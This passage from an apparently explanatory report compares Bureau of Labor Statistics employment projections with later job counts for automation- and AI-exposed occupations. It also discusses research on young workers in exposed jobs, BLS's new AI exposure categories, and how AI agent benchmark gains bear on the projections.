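| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Laborers and stock movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Retail salespersons | +8.3% | +0.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
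| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the at-risk occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All occupations in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Across the 26 occupations with complete figures, the median error was about 13 percentage points, a rough guide to how wide Heppner's ranges would need to be. Twelve of the 26 occupations lost jobs, and BLS had projected growth for eight of them. Rosenthal had described the same reluctance to project declines two decades earlier.

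The match for the whole group is also partly luck, because two errors offset each other. BLS overestimated growth in the economy as a whole, and it underestimated how well the occupations that writers on automation considered at risk would do relative to others. It expected them to grow more slowly than average, but they grew slightly faster.

Handel grouped the occupations by the kind of technology likely to affect them, and BLS's errors went in opposite directions for the two groups. BLS projected 8.7 percent growth for occupations threatened mainly by robots and AI, such as truck drivers and interpreters, and their employment grew by 13.9 percent. It projected 7.1 percent growth for occupations also affected by older computing, such as websites and office software, and their employment grew by 2.7 percent. BLS seems to have underestimated the slow effects of familiar technologies. But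 the causes are mixed, since BLS attributed most of the expected decline in programmers to offshoring, and some programmers may just have been relabeled "software developers" in the data.

Handel contrasts this record with a 47 percent loss of jobs over two decades, which he treats as Frey and Osborne's forecast. But in his slides for Technequality, a European research project, he quotes them as calling 47 percent of jobs only "potentially automatable" over perhaps a decade or two. People may keep doing a job long after a machine could do it. Frey and Osborne's scores would have been a very poor estimate of how many jobs would disappear by 2018, but Atalay's test shows that they were useful for ranking occupations.

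### The case for caution

Handel found that only 15 percent of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018. Four of the 26 at-risk occupations (surgeons, programmers, journalists and telemarketers) shrank that much from 2008 to 2018. That is also 15 percent, so the occupations experts listed as at risk were not noticeably more likely to decline that steeply. Handel doubts that robots explain the fall in surgeons.

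If BLS had projected a steep fall for every occupation on the list, it would have been right about those four and wrong about the other 22. It would have discouraged people from becoming interpreters in a decade when their number rose by half. BLS has made this kind of error before, for example in its 1988–2000 projections for factory workers and laborers. These cases support the BLS policy of adjusting conservatively, at least when the alternative is to project a collapse.

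But BLS could use a formula like Atalay's, in which a high automation score lowers an occupation's projected growth a little without anyone having to decide that the occupation will disappear. Raising the score from 50 to 90 percent takes about 7 percentage points off ten-year growth. This adjustment would have moved the projection for truck drivers modestly in the wrong direction, but it would have made the projections for the 2010s more accurate overall.

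To do the same for generative AI, BLS would need to estimate how strongly AI exposure affects employment, and it has only a few years of data for that. It could not safely reuse the estimate from the 2010s, because Frey and Osborne's scores mostly tracked how routine a job was, and language models can also do less routine work such as writing, translating and programming.

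## AI-era projections compared with the evidence so far

It will be years before anyone can judge the accuracy of BLS's AI-era projections, but BLS has already revised them twice. The revisions show how its view of AI has changed, and each includes a new count of jobs to compare with the older projections.

| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 | BLS's main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% | AI speeds up coding, but cheaper software and new AI systems raise demand |
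| Computer programmers | −9.6% | −6.0% | −7.3% | AI automates repetitive coding, and some skilled tasks move to developers |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% | −5.3% | Chatbots filter inquiries, so fewer staff can help more customers |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% | −0.3% | AI speeds up contract review, discovery and research |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | −5.1% | −5.5% | Software estimates payouts from photographs of damage |

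For the 2023–33 set, which rests on information from June 2024, Machovec and colleagues saw "no clear evidence" that AI's productivity gains would outweigh the demand for software developers, and BLS projected 303,700 more developers by 2033. In the newest set, BLS projects 174,700 more by 2035, a cut of more than two-fifths. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2026), a page of BLS's handbook, explains its projection only with reasons for growth, such as AI, robotics and computer security, and doesn't show why BLS lowered the figure.

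BLS also lowered its projections for other computer jobs. It had projected 8.2 percent growth for database administrators, expecting demand from companies preparing their data for AI, but now projects a decline of 0.1 percent. For computer user support specialists, the projection went from 5.1 percent growth to a 3.5 percent decline. Projected growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole fell from 12.9 percent to 10.1 percent and then to 7.3 percent, although BLS still expects the number of data scientists to increase by about a third.

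BLS has revised its view of AI's effect mainly by expecting less growth in computing. Changes in projected growth for all occupations, which went from 4.0 to 3.1 to 3.5 percent, explain little of this. For office and administrative support, BLS projected only a slightly larger decline in the 2025–35 release (4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs) than in the 2024–34 set (3.9 percent).

One of the biggest revisions was outside computing. Machovec and colleagues discussed "robo-advisors", apps that give automated investment advice, and argued that older clients with complicated finances would still want a human advisor. BLS projected that the number of personal financial advisors would rise 17.1 percent, but two sets of projections later the figure is 1.4 percent. The population is still ageing, so the revision must have another cause, perhaps newer employment data or a different view of the apps.

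The steep declines BLS projects are in jobs that older office technology was already reducing: 34.4 percent for word processors and typists, 26.0 percent for switchboard operators, and 25.5 percent for data entry keyers. AI is a large part of BLS's reasoning for the five occupations in the table, and none of them has a projected loss above 10 percent.

### A decade's decline in one year

The latest official counts are for 2025, the starting point for the newest projections. The next table compares them with the 2024–34 projections. The figures come from BLS and, for developers, from *National Employment Trends* on O*NET OnLine, a government career site that republishes BLS data. The programmer figures are from BLS's *Computer Programmers* (2025).

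| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Jobs in 2025 | Change in one year | Projected change over ten years | Jobs projected for 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 | +1.4% | +15.8% | 1,961,400 |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 | 110,800 | −8.6% | −6.0% | 113,900 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,814,000 | 2,666,000 | −5.3% | −5.5% | 2,660,300 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 404,900 | +7.6% | +0.2% | 376,800 |
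| Claims adjusters | 356,100 | 376,100 | +5.6% | −5.1% | 337,900 |

Customer service is the most striking case because of its size. It lost 148,000 jobs in one year, when BLS had projected a loss of 153,700 over ten. *Customer Service Representatives*, the BLS handbook page for 2022–32, gives the projection from the set before those in the table. It projected a loss of 162,700 jobs from a base of 2,982,900, which would leave about 2,820,000 in 2032. Employment was already below that level by 2024, and it fell by 10.6 percent from 2022 to 2025.

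The percentages alone don't show this. BLS has projected a decline of about 5 percent four times in a row, each time from a smaller base. Between the last two sets of projections, projected employment for the mid-2030s fell by 136,000, even though the projected percentage decline became slightly smaller. Updating the projections each year keeps the starting point current but also hides past errors.

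Programmer employment fell even faster. The US had 139,400 programmers in 2023, according to the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, and BLS projected 126,000 for 2033. Employment dropped below that projection within a year, and by 2025 it was down a fifth from 2023.

The decline in programmer jobs is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it began long before language models existed. *Employed full time*, a household-survey series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007. And while programmers lost 28,600 jobs from 2023 to 2025, software developers gained 25,700, so the combined total barely changed, going from 1,831,500 to 1,828,600. Some programmers may simply have a new job title. But the combined total doesn't support the BLS projections so far either, since those for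 2023–33 implied growth of nearly 16 percent across the two occupations and there was none in the first two years.

BLS expected AI to hold back employment of paralegals and claims adjusters, but both occupations grew much faster than total employment, which rose only 0.2 percent. Glassdoor, a jobs website, later found that employment in the claims adjusting industry fell about 21 percent in the year to May 2026, as Insurance Business reported in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (2026). That figure includes the industry's office staff and leaves out most adjusters, who work in other industries. BLS's *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* (2026) puts 35 percent of adjusters at property and similar insurers and 13 percent in the federal government. The number of adjusters also varies with floods and fires, so a year with fewer disasters could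 explain part of the fall.

Five occupations are a small sample. In its article on the 2024–34 projections, BLS listed 24 occupations that it expected AI to affect, from graphic designers to radiologists, which together had 11.9 million jobs. Fifteen of them shrank in 2025. All 24 combined lost about 85,000 jobs, or 0.7 percent, while BLS had projected a loss of about 99,000 over the decade. This tentatively suggests that the projected declines were too small, but the total depends heavily on one doubtful figure. Employment of medical secretaries reportedly rose by 129,000, or 15 percent, in a single year. Without that occupation, the group would have lost about 214,000 jobs.

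### Why these figures are not grades

BLS projects employment only for the target year, so a sharp fall in the first year doesn't show whether the projection will be accurate. If customer service employment stayed at its 2025 level until 2034, BLS's projection for that year would be off by 0.2 percent. If it kept falling at the 2025 rate, about 1.6 million jobs would remain, a million fewer than BLS projected.

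The business cycle also complicates the comparison, because BLS assumes full employment in 2034 and 2025 was a year of very weak hiring. Part of that weakness had nothing to do with AI. Axios's *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) noted reports that attributed slower job growth partly to a steep drop in immigration. Technology companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, so any comparison that starts around then starts near a peak.

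BLS builds its employment counts from three surveys, according to its *Employment Projections Data Overview* (2025). The main source for occupations pools employers' answers over three years, so a sudden change in hiring shows up late. A change in how employers label their staff can also look like hiring or firing. Relabeling plausibly explains some of the 15 percent jump in medical secretaries, which came as the count of general secretaries fell by 54,000, because healthcare is not growing fast enough to need that many more secretaries in a year. The 18 percent drop in technical writers in 2025 is suspect for the same reason, particularly because the occupation is so small.

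### Research on workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records avoid some of these difficulties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age within occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. It began in late 2022, before most employers had done much with AI, so the end of the technology hiring boom may explain part of it.

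If the finding holds up, the official outlook doesn't capture it, because BLS projects one number for each occupation and doesn't divide it by age or experience. Employment of software developers could rise by 1.4 percent a year while it became much harder to get a first job as one, which is what students consulting the handbook are looking for.

Broader studies found little disruption. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) used the same kind of dissimilarity index that BLS economists use and found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet arrived. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. These results are compatible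 with the payroll study, because if companies adjust by not replacing juniors who leave, few people are laid off and the occupational mix changes slowly.

### The AI exposure categories

In August 2026, alongside the 2025–35 projections, BLS began labeling every detailed occupation as having low, moderate, high or very high AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) describes the method, which combines five outside sources.

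Three of the five sources are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents how ten AI applications relate to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had experts and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and Eisfeldt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for a similar assessment. The other two sources are based on actual use. Massenkoff and McCrory matched work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and software requests to it, to the tasks of each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that people hand over entirely. Tomlinson and colleagues did a similar analysis for Microsoft's Copilot and took into account how often it succeeded.

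These scores use different scales, so BLS converts each one to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, if an occupation ranks at 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 on the theoretical measures and at 0.40 and 0.80 on usage, its medians are 0.90 and 0.60. The usage median is the average of only two ranks, so one unusual score can shift it a lot. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 831 occupations into four groups with similar pairs of medians. Some sources don't cover every occupation, and BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks, affecting 75 occupations.

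The top group contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The labels only compare occupations with each other, so the theoretical ranks would not change if AI became twice as capable at every task. "Low" means lower than other occupations, and BLS warns that it does not mean safe.

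The theoretical sources also assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before AI agents could carry out long projects. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation, an omission that matters for designers and animators. All five treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks. If AI did nine-tenths of a lawyer's work but a human still had to sign off on every document, the measures would show high exposure and not account for that bottleneck. The categories don't distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and BLS says the categories don't predict adoption or job losses.

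Massenkoff and McCrory found that BLS's 2024–34 projections show slightly slower growth for occupations more exposed to AI. Each additional 10 percentage points on their exposure measure was associated with 0.6 percentage points less projected growth over the decade. At that rate, BLS would project 3 points less growth for an occupation with half its work exposed than for one with none, a small difference compared with BLS's usual errors for individual occupations.

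Massenkoff and McCrory took the relationship between their exposure measure and the BLS projections as some support for their measure. But some agreement was likely from the start, because BLS staff used exposure scores from Felten and colleagues, and later from Eloundou and colleagues, to guide their research, and Massenkoff and McCrory built the Eloundou ratings into their measure. The relationship shows that BLS acted on exposure to a small degree, but it is not evidence about whether exposed occupations will grow more slowly.

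### Has progress left its historical pace?

BLS's projections depend on technology keeping to its historical pace. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, directly measures AI's ability to do paid work by counting how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

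The official economic figures available for comparison are older and show much less change. BLS assumes that productivity will grow 1.7 percent a year, the same rate as in 2014–24. In mid-2025, roughly 9 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Both figures predate nearly all of the rise in the index, so they can't show how these agents have affected the economy.

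On one reading, BLS's condition has already failed, because a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months has no obvious parallel among the technologies in BLS's historical data. BLS's research procedure is also too slow to keep up. It published its 2025–35 projections in August 2026, and by November the top model scored about twice as high on the index as other leading models.

On the opposite reading, the relationships BLS extrapolates between output, hours and occupations can stay stable for years while a technology improves, because companies have to reorganize before they can use it. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief, whereas much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing. An agent that fails on most projects still needs someone to check its work. Even a large productivity boom might have a precedent, since US output per hour grew by close to 3 percent a year from the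 mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

The second reading is right that AI's capability alone doesn't invalidate the projections. But it assumes that companies will be slow to adopt AI, and they have ten years to reorganize over the projection period. The 2035 figures will hold only if adoption stays slow well into the 2030s or demand grows enough to absorb the productivity gains. These conditions matter more for some occupations than for others. Almost every step of BLS's projection of 174,700 more software developers depends on AI, while its projection of 847,300 more home health and personal care aides depends mainly on how many people grow old and who pays for their care.
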